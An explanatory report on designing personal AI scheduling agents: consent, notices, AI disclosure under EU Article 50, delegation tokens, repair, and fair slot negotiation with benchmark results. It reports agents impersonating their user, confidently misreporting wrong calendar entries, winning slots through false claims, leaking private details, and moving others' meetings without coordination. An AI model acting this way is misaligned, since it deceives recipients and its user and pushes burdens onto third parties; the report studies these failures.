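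An agent should ask in advance only when an action is burdensome or hard to reverse. Shi and DiFranzo recommend checks before such actions, and also before any action that affects people other than the user. Their second criterion is too broad for a personal agent, since almost every message it sends affects someone. It is better to consider how much the action burdens that person and how easily it can be undone.

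| What the agent wants to do | Whose agreement it needs first |
|---|---|
| Invite Dana to a meeting at an hour when she is free | Nobody's beyond Ana's. The invitation is itself the question. |
| Move a one-to-one that Eli has accepted | Eli's, because he may have planned his day around it. |
| Promise a client that Ben will send figures by Thursday | Ben's, unless Ana has the authority to assign him the work. |
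| Tell the client that Ben has been ill | Ben's, because the client can't unlearn it. |
| Record a meeting | That of everyone in the meeting. |

A company could reduce the questions further by letting employees record their preferences once. Dana could choose to hear from agents only about times, and every agent in the company would check her setting before writing. For outsiders such as Farah, the agent could offer a choice in its first message.

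An agent can decide when to ask Eli with the same calculation it uses for Ana. If a question takes half a minute of Eli's time and an unwelcome move would waste half an hour of it, asking is worthwhile when the chance that he would object is greater than 1 in 60.

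## Telling people what an agent did and letting them correct it

Even when an agent may act without asking, the people it affects need to know what it has done. Suppose Ana and Ben have a half-hour pricing review every Wednesday at 2. A client asks to see Ana at that time, and her agent moves the review to Thursday at 11. From an ordinary calendar update, Ben would learn the new time, but not who moved the meeting, whether Ana knows, or how long he has to object. A better notice might read:

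> **Your pricing review with Ana has moved to Thursday at 11.** Ben, this message is from Ana's AI agent, which moved the review from Wednesday at 2 because a client has asked to see Ana that day. Ana lets the agent move meetings she organises, and on 2 November you told it that this one could move to any free time in the same week. The agent will not confirm the client's visit before 4 pm today, so if you reply "undo" by then, the review goes back to Wednesday at 2. After 4 pm, you can still decline Thursday or suggest another time. Ana has not read this message, but you can ring her on extension 214 and mention change 1187.

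Ben now knows what changed, that an AI agent changed it and whom the agent was acting for. He also knows what permission the agent relied on, what he can still change and whom to contact.

The notice should include the permission because Ben may know it is wrong. Perhaps he agreed to flexible times for a different meeting, or withdrew his agreement last week. If the notice left the permission out, he could complain about Thursday without being able to point out the mistake behind it.

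The 4 pm deadline works only because the agent tells Ben before it confirms the client's visit. If it confirmed the visit first, Ana would have to cancel on the client for Ben to get his Wednesday back.

The notice omits the client's name and everything else the agent did for Ana that morning. Shi and DiFranzo recommend showing affected people only the action that involves them, the claimed basis for it, who is responsible and how to get it corrected. Ben would learn little more about his own meeting from a full log, but he would learn a good deal about Ana's clients.

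### Before the action, at the time or afterwards

| When Ben hears | What he can do | When this works best |
|---|---|---|
| Before the action | Object while nothing has changed | The action is hard to undo, or would force him to rearrange his day |
| At the time | Adjust his plans, or reverse the change within a set period | The change is easy to reverse and affects the next day or two |
| Afterwards | Check the result and correct it | The change is small and needs nothing from him, or the agent had to act at once |

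Telling Ben in advance gives him the most influence, but he also has to read about changes that may never happen. Advance notice doesn't replace his consent when the agent needs it.

For small changes, a digest that lists several at once is often better than separate alerts. Suppose Ana's agent makes six changes in a day to the rooms and agendas of meetings that Ben will attend next week. If he needs half a minute to read each change and another minute to get back to work after each interruption, six alerts take nine minutes and one digest takes four. Ben can also notice patterns in a digest that he might miss in single alerts, such as the same meeting moving three times in a month.

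Whether the agent alerts Ben immediately or waits for the daily digest should depend on when he needs the information, not on how important the meeting is. If the digest arrives at 4 pm, news of a room change for next week's board meeting can wait for it. But if the agent moves tomorrow's routine chat from 10 am to 9 am after today's digest has gone out, Ben needs an alert.

### Writing as the user and writing for the user

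An agent writes *as* Ana if recipients would think the message came from Ana herself. It writes *for* Ana if they can see that an agent sent it on her behalf. If the agent only drafts a message, and Ana reads it and sends it herself, the message is hers, like a letter that an assistant drafts for an executive to sign.

A user may want an agent to write as an assistant but find that it writes as the user. In January 2026 Claire Vo, who hosts the podcast *How I AI*, spent a day testing Clawdbot, an agent its developer later renamed OpenClaw. *My 24 Hours with Clawdbot (aka Moltbot)* (Vo, 2026) describes how she named the agent Polly and gave it its own email address. She then asked it to email podcast guests about rescheduling. According to *I gave Clawdbot (aka Moltbot) full access to my computer*, a Lenny's Newsletter summary of the episode where Vo recounts the trial, the agent wrote to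 the guests as Vo, not as her assistant. It also sent the emails immediately, because she had not told it to draft them for her review.

The newsletter concludes that Clawdbot is biased towards impersonation. One user's trial is weak evidence for that, and Vo ran the agent on Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model. But the trial does show that an agent with its own address can still fail to identify itself. A guest who found the message inconsiderate would have blamed Vo for words she hadn't read, and one who replied with something personal would have expected only Vo to see it.

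*How to Safely Delegate Calendar Scheduling to an AI Agent*, a guide from Vo's company, ChatPRD, recommends that the agent create events on its own calendar, invite the user, and identify itself as an assistant in any note. Vo had tried this with one event, and it worked. The guest can then see who sent the invitation, and the agent never needs permission to change the user's calendar.

During the trial, Vo let Polly add games and piano lessons to a shared family calendar. Polly confidently confirmed that it had added them, but every event was off by one day. An agent should therefore base its notice on what the calendar shows after the change, not on the change it intended. After the trial, Vo uninstalled Polly and deleted its keys. A guest who had only Polly's address might then have received no reply, so a notice should also name a person to contact.

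### From Duplex to Article 50

The argument over whether software should identify itself is older than today's agents. In May 2018 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played recordings of Duplex, a system that phoned businesses to make bookings. In one, Duplex asked a hair salon for an appointment "for a client" and said "mm-hmm" while the employee looked for a time. She could tell the caller was acting for someone else, but not that it was software.

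Critics accused Google of designing Duplex to deceive the people it called. Natural speech had some justification, since a stilted robot might take up more of an employee's time or make her hang up. But Duplex could speak naturally and still disclose that it was a machine. Google promised within days to add this disclosure, and later versions introduced themselves as Google's automated booking service.

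A California law that took effect in July 2019 prohibited people from using a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity, but only when the aim was to sell something or influence a vote. The law therefore would not apply to an agent that moves Ben's pricing review.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply this to agents that make bookings, manage correspondence or negotiate. Under the guidelines, an agent must disclose that it is an AI and which person it is acting for.

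A label at the top of an email is one acceptable form of notice. A line in the terms of service, hidden data that only a machine can read, or a vague word such as "assistant" isn't enough on its own. One clear notice before the first interaction is usually enough. The Commission wants reminders in riskier situations but warns that people stop noticing labels they see too often.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The duty to name the user is probably less secure than the duty to disclose the AI, because Article 50 itself mentions only disclosing the AI.

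Several situations remain outside the rule or close to its edge:

- **Messages the user sends.** Ana need not disclose AI help if she properly reviews a message and sends it herself. The mere possibility of reviewing it doesn't count. It is less clear whether a quick tap on a preview card does.
- **Calendar changes without a message.** The Commission defines interaction as a two-way exchange, and includes actions by an AI system that prompt a human response. A meeting update that Ben can accept or decline seems to fit. If so, an update like the one Copilot sends when it moves a one-to-one would have to mention the software.
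- **Agents dealing only with agents.** If Ana's agent and Ben's agent exchange data in the background and nothing is meant to reach a person, Article 50's duty to inform people doesn't apply.

The duty falls on the company that provides the agent, even if it is outside the EU, as long as people in the EU use the agent's output. Ana therefore wouldn't break this rule if her agent concealed itself, but its maker might. A large company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to a national authority. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* adds that the EU's AI Office is responsible when one company provides both the agent and the general-purpose model it runs on.

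Recent changes to the Act's dates did not delay this duty. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. In Article 50, it changed only the deadline for machine-readable marks on AI-generated content. Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks, and that extension has also ended.

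### Does the cost of a label justify silence?

A user may have a reason to hide the agent, since people can think less of someone who uses AI to write. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, 2025) reports two online experiments that tested this. Participants imagined planning a neighbourhood event with a friend, then read a message from him. Half saw a label stating that parts of the message "were written with the help of AI".

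In the first experiment, 119 people rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person and a cold person would each be to write as John did. The researchers divided the "warm" rating by the sum of both ratings. If someone gave 6 for a warm person and 2 for a cold one, the score was 6/8, or 0.75. A score of 0.5 means the message is no evidence of whether its sender is warm or cold.

Without a label, John's apology averaged 0.75 and a message blaming the participant averaged 0.39. With the label, both averaged 0.50. The label clearly affected the two kinds of message differently, although the change for the blaming message was not statistically significant on its own.

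In the second experiment, 280 people rated John's warmth directly, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| John's message | Warmth without a label | Warmth with an AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Brag | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The label significantly lowered readers' ratings of John's warmth when he thanked or apologised, but made no significant difference when he bragged or blamed others. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that readers treat an AI-assisted message as weaker evidence of the sender's character, whether good or bad. If readers disliked people for using AI, the label would have lowered all four ratings.

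Disclosure can be unfair to Ana if she is truly sorry and only wants help with the wording. A label would make her seem less sorry than she is, and a colleague who hid the same help would look better. But Ben thinks better of someone who apologises partly because he assumes that person made the effort, which is a reason not to hide the agent. If it wrote and sent the apology without Ana reading it, and Ben wasn't told, he would give her credit for effort she didn't make.

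Saying nothing may not protect her for long either. Khadpe and colleagues cite earlier research in which people judged others less warm on the mere suspicion that they had used AI to write their profiles.

The penalty is also likely to be smaller for messages that make arrangements, because people don't usually look for warmth in "Thursday at 11". But the experiments didn't test such messages, and the label did lower John's average rating for competence, from 4.70 to 4.09. Participants most often guessed that John had used AI because he needed help finding the right words. Ben is unlikely to think Ana needed that help to suggest a new meeting time, though he might think her disorganised for other reasons.

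It makes sense for the agent to send the notice under its own name and for Ana to write the apology. If the agent has moved Ben's review for the third time, he will probably value a two-line apology from Ana more than a longer, more polished one from the agent.

### Proving which agent acted, and for whom

Ben also needs a way to know that the notice is genuine, because anyone can write "this message comes from Ana's AI agent". *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) treats identity binding, which establishes who acts for whom, as a separate problem from delegation, which limits the authority the agent receives.

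Many agents today use their user's login. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation, because only the user's identity is visible to the service. The alternative is an access token, a kind of digital pass, that identifies both Ana, who delegated the authority, and the agent acting on it.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) describes how a service could check this with three tokens:

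1. A user token identifies Ana.
2. An agent token identifies the agent, and may list its capabilities and limits.
3. A delegation token, which Ana signs digitally, authorises that agent to act for her. It sets out what the agent may do and when the permission expires, or where a service can check whether Ana has withdrawn it.

The service checks that the delegation token refers to a valid user and a valid agent before it grants access. A calendar service could use this to let Ana's agent move her meetings but not delete them, and to add "moved by Ana's AI agent" to the update. Calendar invitations already have an optional field for naming someone who is acting on another person's behalf, but filling it in doesn't prove that the other person agreed.

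Tokens are less reliable when one agent passes work to another. Suppose Ana's agent asks a travel agent's software to change a booking, and that software passes the request to an airline's system. *AI Identity* (2026) finds that no standard ready for everyday use lets every service in such a chain trace the authority for the request back to Ana.

Withdrawing one person's permission may not stop a shared agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a proposal called VERA, in which a shared agent keeps its access as long as one independent line of permission remains valid. If Ana and Chen both authorise a team agent and Ana withdraws, the agent can keep working under Chen's permission. That is convenient for Chen, but Ben can't assume the agent has stopped just because Ana told him she had withdrawn.

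Even a perfect token proves only what Ana permitted, so the sample notice separately mentions Ben's permission for the move.

### What public documents reveal about repair

Shi and DiFranzo audited 63 documents published since 2020 to see how well they explain what happens before and after an agent acts. The set included 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks. For each function, Shi and DiFranzo recorded whether the document described it clearly, partly or not at all.

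| Function | Clearly visible, out of 63 |
|---|---|
| Tool mediation: what tools and systems the agent acts through | 40 |
| Records of what the agent did | 37 |
| A pause or check placed before a consequential action | 6 |
| A checker that is independent of the agent | 4 |
| Recovery: a way to undo or repair an effect | 2 |
| A way for someone to challenge an action and get a remedy | 1 |

The only clear way for people to challenge an agent's actions came from general work on designing AI that people can contest, not from a description of a working agent. Effects on third parties were clearly visible in 30 of the 63 items, but these items rarely explained what those people could do about them.

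The audit covers only public documentation, so more than one of the 63 agents may let people challenge it. A company may have a good complaints process that its technical pages don't mention, and a research paper about an agent's skill at using websites is unlikely to describe one. Shi and DiFranzo also chose items with plenty of technical detail rather than a representative sample, and one person did the main coding. Still, an outsider who wants to know how to challenge an agent would find little help in documents like these.

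Shi and DiFranzo propose following a single action through seven stages. For Ben's pricing review, they would look like this:

1. **Permission.** Ana lets the agent move meetings she organises, and Ben has agreed that this one can move within the week. The agent's access to the calendar doesn't by itself give it either permission.
2. **Action.** The agent changes the time from Wednesday at 2 to Thursday at 11.
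3. **Trace.** A record under number 1187 links the client's request, both permissions, the change and the notice to Ben.
4. **Checkpoint.** The agent waits until 4 pm before it confirms the client's visit, because that is the step that makes the move hard to reverse.
5. **Validation.** A separate program checks that both calendars show Thursday at 11 and that Ben's permission covers this meeting. Asking the same model whether it made a mistake would be a much weaker check.
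6. **Recovery.** Until 4 pm, "undo" restores Wednesday. After that, Ana and Ben have to find another time.
7. **Contestation.** Ben rings Ana and gives her the number. She can find the record, decide whether the agent should have moved the meeting, and exempt it from future moves.

Ben and Ana don't need to see most of this. Shi and DiFranzo warn against turning the seven stages into seven requests for approval, and a half-hour meeting hardly needs even one. But if any stage is missing, a later one may fail. Without the number, for example, Ana might have to search through everything the agent did that day to find the action Ben is complaining about.

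### Restoring a booking and correcting a message

If an agent cancels a meeting room booking by mistake and nobody else has taken the room, the system can restore the booking and the meeting can go ahead as planned. If another team has since booked the room, restoring the first booking would take the room away from them, so the agent has to offer something else, such as a different room.

Once a client has read an email about Ben's illness, no one can undo the disclosure. If the information is false, the agent can send a correction. If it is true, Ana can apologise and ask the client to keep it private. It is best to stop such an email before it goes out, so an agent could hold sensitive emails for ten minutes and show them to its user.

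Many actions have effects of both kinds. The agent can restore Ben's Wednesday meeting in seconds, but if he has already moved a dentist's appointment to free Thursday, that won't return the appointment to its original time. This is another reason to notify him quickly.

Cleaning up an agent's mistakes can make things worse if the agent is still running. Polly recreated some of the wrong family events while Vo was deleting them, so a user should stop the agent first. ChatPRD recommends deleting a wrong event by its ID, sending one corrected invitation, and checking that only one event remains. The correction only needs to go to the people who received the wrong version.

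Ben should be able to challenge what Ana's agent did without having access to the agent. Shi and DiFranzo argue that a colleague shouldn't need the original instructions to dispute a message an agent sent in their name. If the agent moved a meeting, Ben would naturally ask Ana about it. But if it told a client about Ben's illness, his manager or the company's privacy officer should handle the complaint, because Ana would be judging a complaint about herself.

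Ben also needs enough time to check what the agent did. If he comes back from two weeks' leave and the company deletes the agent's records after one week, he can't find out what happened. But if the company keeps them forever, it builds up a detailed history of where its employees were and whom they met. Shi and DiFranzo suggest keeping records for different periods depending on the kind of action, and preserving the relevant ones once someone raises a dispute. A month might be enough for a moved meeting. A disclosure about someone's health could justify keeping the record longer, but letting fewer people read it.

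## How agents negotiate a time and who gives way

Ben would have less to undo if the agents had chosen a better hour. *Learning in automated negotiation* (Renting, 2025) describes the task as finding a slot of the right length that the intended participants, or an acceptable subset of them, commit to attending. This is easy when everyone is free at the same time. Otherwise someone has to move something, and the agents have to choose a slot even though usually only that person knows how disruptive the move would be.

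### Three slots and four people

Suppose in another busy week Ana again needs an hour with Ben, Chen and Dana, and only three slots are possible. The table shows how much trouble each slot would cause each person, from 0 for none to 3 for serious disruption.

| Slot | Ana | Ben | Chen | Dana | Total | Largest burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Wednesday | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
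| Tuesday | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

An agent that serves Ana alone picks Thursday, when her burden is 0. An agent that minimizes the total burden picks Wednesday. An agent that minimizes the largest burden on any one person picks Tuesday, when nobody's burden is more than 1.

Giving more weight to the burden on other people moves the choice from Thursday to Wednesday, but never to Tuesday. If the agent multiplies the others' burden by a weight w and adds Ana's own, Thursday scores 4w, Wednesday 2 and Tuesday 1 + 2w. Thursday has the lowest score when w is below 0.5, and Wednesday does when w is above 0.5. At 0.5, all three score 2. Anyone arguing for Tuesday therefore has to consider how the burden is divided among people, as well as its total.

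Wednesday seems the best choice here because Ana called the meeting and she is the one it inconveniences. If the inconvenience of 2 fell on Dana instead, and she got little out of the meeting, Tuesday would look better. Both arguments depend on a 1 for Ben being as bad as a 1 for Dana, which nobody can check.

The group could also meet without one of the four, but Renting points out that participants may disagree about this too. Ana may think Ben can send a substitute on Thursday, while Ben thinks nobody else can do his part.

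### Repeated meetings and rank

If the four meet every week, a choice that looks fair once can become unfair. Suppose each slot stays as inconvenient for each person as before, and the agents choose Wednesday for the first two weeks. Ana's inconvenience then totals 4 and everyone else's totals 0. In the third week, Wednesday would raise her total to 6 and Tuesday would raise it to 5. Thursday would leave it at 4 and raise Ben's to 3. An agent that tries to keep the largest total small would therefore pick Thursday, which a selfish agent would have picked in the first week.

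When a meeting repeats, choosing the slot with the lowest total inconvenience can also be fair over time. Suppose that slot inconveniences one of four people by 2 points each week, and a different person each time. After four weeks, everyone has borne 2 points. If the agents instead choose a slot each week that inconveniences three people by 1 point each, and take turns sparing the fourth, everyone has borne 3. But the burden often doesn't rotate. The lowest total may come from inconveniencing the same person every week, such as someone who works part-time or lives in another time zone, or from always sparing them, and only a running total for each person would reveal the pattern.

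Rank can change the result without anyone mentioning it. Suppose Ana is a vice president and the company's agents give disruption to her schedule triple weight. Thursday then scores 4, Tuesday 5 and Wednesday 6, so Ben gives way. A senior person's meetings may be hard to move for good reason, such as ten people waiting for a decision. But an honest estimate of the disruption already includes that, so a multiplier for rank counts it twice.

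Agents have to take some account of relationships. Microsoft notes that pushing too hard for a slot with a senior executive may damage a relationship that the user values. This is sensible advice for Ana's agent when it writes to her boss, but if every agent follows it, junior employees will do most of the rescheduling.

### Exaggerated costs

The example so far assumes honest reports, but an agent can get its user a better day by exaggerating. Suppose the agents share their users' burdens and choose the day with the lowest total, but Ana's agent reports 5 for Wednesday instead of 2, and 3 for Tuesday instead of 1. Both days now total 5, so the group chooses Thursday, which totals 4. Ana has no burden that day and Ben has a burden of 3. The real total has doubled from 2 to 4, and nobody can tell without knowing what is in Ana's calendar. Minimising the largest individual burden wouldn't prevent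 this, because Ana's agent could still get Thursday by reporting 4 for each of the other days.

In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a scheduling test between two AI agents, and one of them often got its preferred slot through false claims.

One remedy from economics, the Clarke tax, charges each participant for the extra disruption that their report causes everyone else. Without Ana's report, the others would choose Wednesday, which causes them no disruption. If her false report moves the meeting to Thursday, their disruption rises to 4, so she owes a tax of 4 for avoiding a disruption of 2. Getting Tuesday would leave her with 1 in disruption and 2 in tax, which is also worse than 2 in disruption on Wednesday, so she does best by reporting truthfully.

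Renting reports that researchers have had some success with the Clarke tax, but only under simplified conditions that real applications don't meet. The tax has to be in money or in points that people value as much as their time, and few teams would want to collect it after every meeting. Renting prefers negotiation, partly because it resembles how people already arrange meetings and lets them reveal only what they need to.

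### Three protocols for finding a slot

A protocol specifies which messages agents may send and in what order. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compares AI agents that negotiate in plain English with several programmed protocols that don't use language models. These protocols take three approaches to the same problem.

With **full cost lists**, Ana's agent asks the other agents for a number for every slot. Each agent answers 0 for a free hour, the displacement cost for an entry it can move to another free hour, or "infeasible". Ana's agent adds up the answers for each slot and announces the one with the lowest total, which is Wednesday. This takes very few messages, and it finds the lowest total for the meeting if everyone is honest and no existing group meeting has to move. But it also gives Ana's agent data on how movable every hour is in three other people's calendars.

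Ana's agent goes through the week in order, proposing one slot at a time. The others answer only "possible" or "impossible", and a "possible" commits nobody until Ana's agent confirms. Everyone can make the first slot, Tuesday, so the search stops there. Nobody has had to reveal how inconvenient any slot is, but the group also hasn't found out that Wednesday was less inconvenient. If the agent had started with Thursday, it would have stopped there, with an inconvenience score of 3 for Ben.

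This protocol can also move existing meetings, using a rule that Modi and Veloso proposed in 2004. An old meeting gives way to a new one only if it is easier to reschedule. The difficulty of rescheduling a meeting M is

**D(M) = the sum of σ(a) over every other person a in the meeting**

where σ(a) is a weight for how hard that person is to schedule. Zou and colleagues gave everyone a weight of 1, so the meeting with fewer other people gives way. Ana's new meeting involves three other people and her one-to-one with Eli involves one, so Eli's meeting moves. Its organiser's agent then looks for a new time that everyone in that meeting accepts. If it can't find one, the meeting goes back to its old slot.

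The rule is easy to apply and requires agents to reveal little, but it considers only the number of people in each meeting. Eli may have waited a month to discuss a problem with Ana, but their one-to-one would still give way to a routine meeting of four. Giving senior people more weight would protect their one-to-ones but wouldn't protect Eli's.

The **limited offers** protocol, which Zou and colleagues adapted from work by Farhadi and Jennings, lets an agent trade privacy against convenience. Ana's agent offers a few slots, starting with those that suit Ana best. The others score each slot from 0 (impossible) to 11 (free), and Ana's agent picks the best slot that everyone can manage or makes another offer. If it offers only two slots, they will be Thursday and Tuesday. Tuesday will probably be chosen, and nobody will consider Wednesday, because it suits Ana least.

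The agent decides how many slots to offer by choosing the number L that gives the highest value of

**U(L) = p(v + s) − cL − r(1 − p), where p = 1 − (1 − q)^L**

Here q is the chance that any one slot suits the others, and p is the chance that at least one of the L slots does. The average value of the offered slots to the user is v, and s is a bonus for reaching any agreement. The privacy lost for each slot the agent reveals is c, and r is the penalty for having to try again.

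Suppose q is 0.5, v is 0.8, and s and r are both 1. If the privacy loss is 0.1 per slot, the agent does best by offering four slots, which gives it a 94% chance of agreement. If the privacy loss rises to 0.5, it does best by offering two, and the chance falls to 75%.

A ledger of points discourages the other agents from exaggerating. For any score above 0, an agent loses 11 points minus the score, so it loses nothing for saying that a slot is free, 3 points for a score of 8, and 9 points for a score of 2. An agent that accepts an inconvenient slot gets points back, with a bonus if it could also have managed other slots. But an agent loses no points for a score of 0, which means that the slot is impossible. Ben's agent could therefore falsely claim that Thursday is impossible and give up only the chance to earn points by accepting it.

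### What PTIME's designers learned from deployment

All three protocols assume that every participant has an agent, and that the agent has information on how disruptive each change would be. PTIME, a personal scheduling agent from the 2000s that was part of a larger AI assistant called CALO, had to work where these assumptions did not always hold. It turned a request such as "next tues afternoon with nigel and kim" into preferences about time, place and participants, and it could relax any of them if no slot satisfied them all.

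*Deploying a Personalized Time Management Agent* (Berry, Conley and colleagues, 2006) lists several difficulties with PTIME, a calendar agent: solving large scheduling problems, coordinating several agents, making PTIME usable and reliable, and learning users' preferences without pestering them. *Conflict Negotiation Among Personal Calendar Agents* (Berry, Albright and colleagues, 2006) reports basic solutions to the fundamental problems, but adds that deploying PTIME raised further issues that mattered for its adoption. The agent had to fit into the user's existing environment and normal way of working, and respect her authority and privacy.

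PTIME also had to work in an open environment, where it couldn't control whom it dealt with. Renting expects a similar problem during a long transition in which only some people have agents. People answer more slowly than software, so if the agents of Ana, Ben and Chen agree on a slot within seconds, Dana, who has no agent, may be left with the slots nobody else wanted. Their agents should keep the choice open until she has had a reasonable time to reply. Renting also warns that some users could end up with worse calendars because their agents represent them badly.

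### How CalBench works

CalBench, published in May 2026, tests whether AI agents can schedule meetings when each can see only its own user's calendar. Each game has five agents and 16 time slots. Five meetings arrive one after another, and each involves three of the agents. The calendars contain free hours, errands that the agents can move and entries that they can't. Every errand and earlier meeting has a private description, which an agent doesn't need to share to schedule anything.

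Each meeting goes through four phases:

1. The participants' agents exchange messages, and may contact agents outside the meeting.
2. Agents outside the meeting that have been drawn into the conversation can move their own copy of an earlier meeting to make room.
3. Each participant's agent separately enters the new meeting in its calendar and moves whatever stands in the way.
4. The software checks that everyone chose the same slot and that all the earlier meetings still match.

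The benchmark has 90 tasks. In 45 of them every change has the same cost, and in the other 45 errands have low, medium or high costs. The agents see these as 1, 10 and 100, because in early trials models often treated 1, 2 and 3 as much the same. Zou and colleagues convert them back to 1, 2 and 3 for the results. They also calculate the lowest-cost schedule possible with full knowledge of all five calendars. Excess cost is how much higher the cost to an agent's user is than in that schedule, and it counts as 0 if the user's cost is lower.

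The fairness measure starts from the same difference, but keeps the negative values. If e is what a user pays beyond their cost in the cheapest schedule, and ē is the average of e over everyone in the game, then

**unfairness = |e − ē|**

averaged over an agent's games. A low score means that any extra cost fell evenly.

For privacy, Zou and colleagues use a measure called Valuations of Possible States (VPS). An observer starts with no idea whether another person is busy in a given slot, so it assigns a probability of 0.5. The privacy loss is how far the conversation moves the observer from that starting point, added up over all the slots:

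**VPS = Σ |bₖ − 0.5|**

where bₖ is the observer's belief about slot k afterwards. Suppose Ana's agent comes away 90% sure that Dana is busy on Thursday at 4 and 20% sure that she is busy on Tuesday at 10, and has learned nothing about her other hours. Dana's privacy loss is 0.4 + 0.3, or 0.7.

The researchers could not inspect a language model's beliefs directly, so after every round they asked each agent how its beliefs about the others' calendars had changed. To measure leakage, they counted only changes towards the truth and subtracted an allowance for necessary communication. An AI judge that read the messages found more leakage than the agents reported, so the figures are probably too low.

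### CalBench's results

Seven models worked in mixed teams. When every change had the same cost, they scheduled between 77.0% and 93.3% of their meetings, and their excess costs differed little, ranging from 0.18 to 0.44. The differences between models were clearer when costs varied.

| Model, with varied costs | Meetings scheduled | Excess cost | Unfairness | Privacy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
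| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.4% | 0.38 | 0.964 | 15.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.2% | 0.43 | 0.913 | 12.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.7% | 0.36 | 0.748 | 8.10 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 79.3% | 0.53 | 0.662 | 8.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.5% | 0.59 | 0.721 | 7.21 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.0% | 0.24 | 0.627 | 3.49 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 76.8% | 1.49 | 1.376 | 4.60 |

Agents could schedule meetings without doing it well. DeepSeek V4 Pro scheduled the most meetings but revealed the most about its users' calendars. Llama 4 Maverick scheduled fewer but did best on the other three measures. In a separate analysis of 630 cases, agents scheduled every meeting in 358, but in about a quarter of those the schedule was still worse for their users than the best one possible. Sending more messages didn't reliably lead to better schedules.

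Agents that spoke first in a meeting lost an average of 4.71 slots' worth of privacy, compared with 3.78 for those that spoke later, but their users' costs did not differ significantly. The first speaker has to suggest times without information about how much the others will reveal. Agents that meet often could take turns speaking first.

The programmed protocols faced the same tasks.

| Protocol, with varied costs | Meetings scheduled | Excess cost | Unfairness | Privacy loss |
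|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cost lists | 100% | 0.32 | 0.665 | 12.40 |
| Limited offers, up to 12 slots | 99.1% | 0.46 | 0.816 | 23.55 |
| Limited offers, up to 2 slots | 48.9% | 2.08 | 1.865 | 0.00 |
| One proposal at a time | 63.1% | 3.64 | 1.376 | 0.08 |

When given full cost lists, a simple program scheduled every meeting, so the meetings that the language models failed to schedule were possible. Their failures included entering the same meeting in different slots and trying to move fixed entries. Most of these models are small or have stronger successors, so current agents would probably fail to schedule fewer meetings.

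Offers of up to 12 slots have almost twice the measured privacy loss of full cost lists, partly because the measure registers whether an agent can free an hour but not the cost it reports for the change. A message giving Thursday a cost of 3 for Ben counts the same as one giving it a cost of 1, so full cost lists look more private than they are. Zou and colleagues also calculate privacy loss differently for protocols and language models, so the two tables' privacy figures can't be compared directly.

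None of the agents in the main test revealed the private description of a calendar entry. In an earlier set of 504 games, some of which included an agent that probed for information, Zou and colleagues found 35 messages that did, for example by mentioning a medical appointment. Agents also shifted other people's inconvenience onto third parties, which a user can't prevent by giving their own agent better instructions. In 74 cases an agent moved an earlier meeting without coordinating with the others in it, which would leave someone like Eli alone in the meeting room.

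### Why silence can be unfair

GPT-5.4 Mini lost little privacy in the games with varied costs, but it had the highest excess cost and the least even split. Zou and colleagues examined its messages to find out why. It proposed slots about as often as the other models and reported its availability at least as often, but it mentioned its own costs or constraints in only 6.3% of cases, compared with 29.2% for the others.

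If Ben, Chen and Dana each say only that they could manage any of Ana's three slots, Ana's agent can't tell which slot suits them best. It has only Ana's preferences to go on, so it picks Thursday, which is no inconvenience to her, even if it is meant to be fair. Ben ends up with an inconvenience of 3 because his agent didn't share how inconvenient each slot was for him. The assistant that answered for Avi in *PiSAs* revealed just as little.

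The programmed protocols support this explanation, since the two that revealed least also had the highest excess costs and the least even splits. But those two also differ from the others in ways besides disclosure, and Llama 4 Maverick had both the lowest privacy loss and the fairest split among the language models. It played fewer games than GPT-5.4 Mini, so its exact scores are less certain, but they suggest that privacy and fairness don't always conflict, and that whether they do depends on what an agent withholds.

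Ben's agent could have said, "Thursday would be very hard for Ben, but the other two are fine." That would let Ana's agent rule out Thursday without revealing what Ben is doing then or what the rest of his week looks like. CalBench's instructions allowed this. They forbade agents to share their exact costs but let them describe in words how difficult a change would be.

Such answers work only if people can trust them. Zou and colleagues assumed that all agents report truthfully and left exaggeration to future work. If everyone in an office always answered "very hard", the answers would not help Ana's agent decide who should give way.

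### SocialReasoning-Bench and the user's share

Microsoft's SocialReasoning-Bench, also from May 2026, measures how good a slot an agent gets for its own user. In its calendar tasks, an agent receives a meeting request from another person's agent. Each slot has a value between 0 and 1 for the user, and the other person's preferences are the exact reverse. At least three slots are free for both, and the other agent always begins by asking for a time when the user is busy. The two agents have up to ten rounds to agree.

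The main score, outcome optimality, is

**(v − v_min) / (v_max − v_min)**

where v is the value to the user of the agreed slot, and v_max and v_min are the values of the best and worst slots that both could attend. If three slots are worth 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 to Ana and her agent settles for the middle one, it scores 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43.

The four models tested (GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) almost always booked a meeting, but on average the slot fell below the midpoint for the user and favored the other person. In the benchmark's price negotiations, the models conceded nearly everything. Telling the agents to consult all their sources and argue for the user helped, but not enough. GPT-5.4's score on the calendar tasks rose by 0.21, while GPT-4.1's hardly changed.

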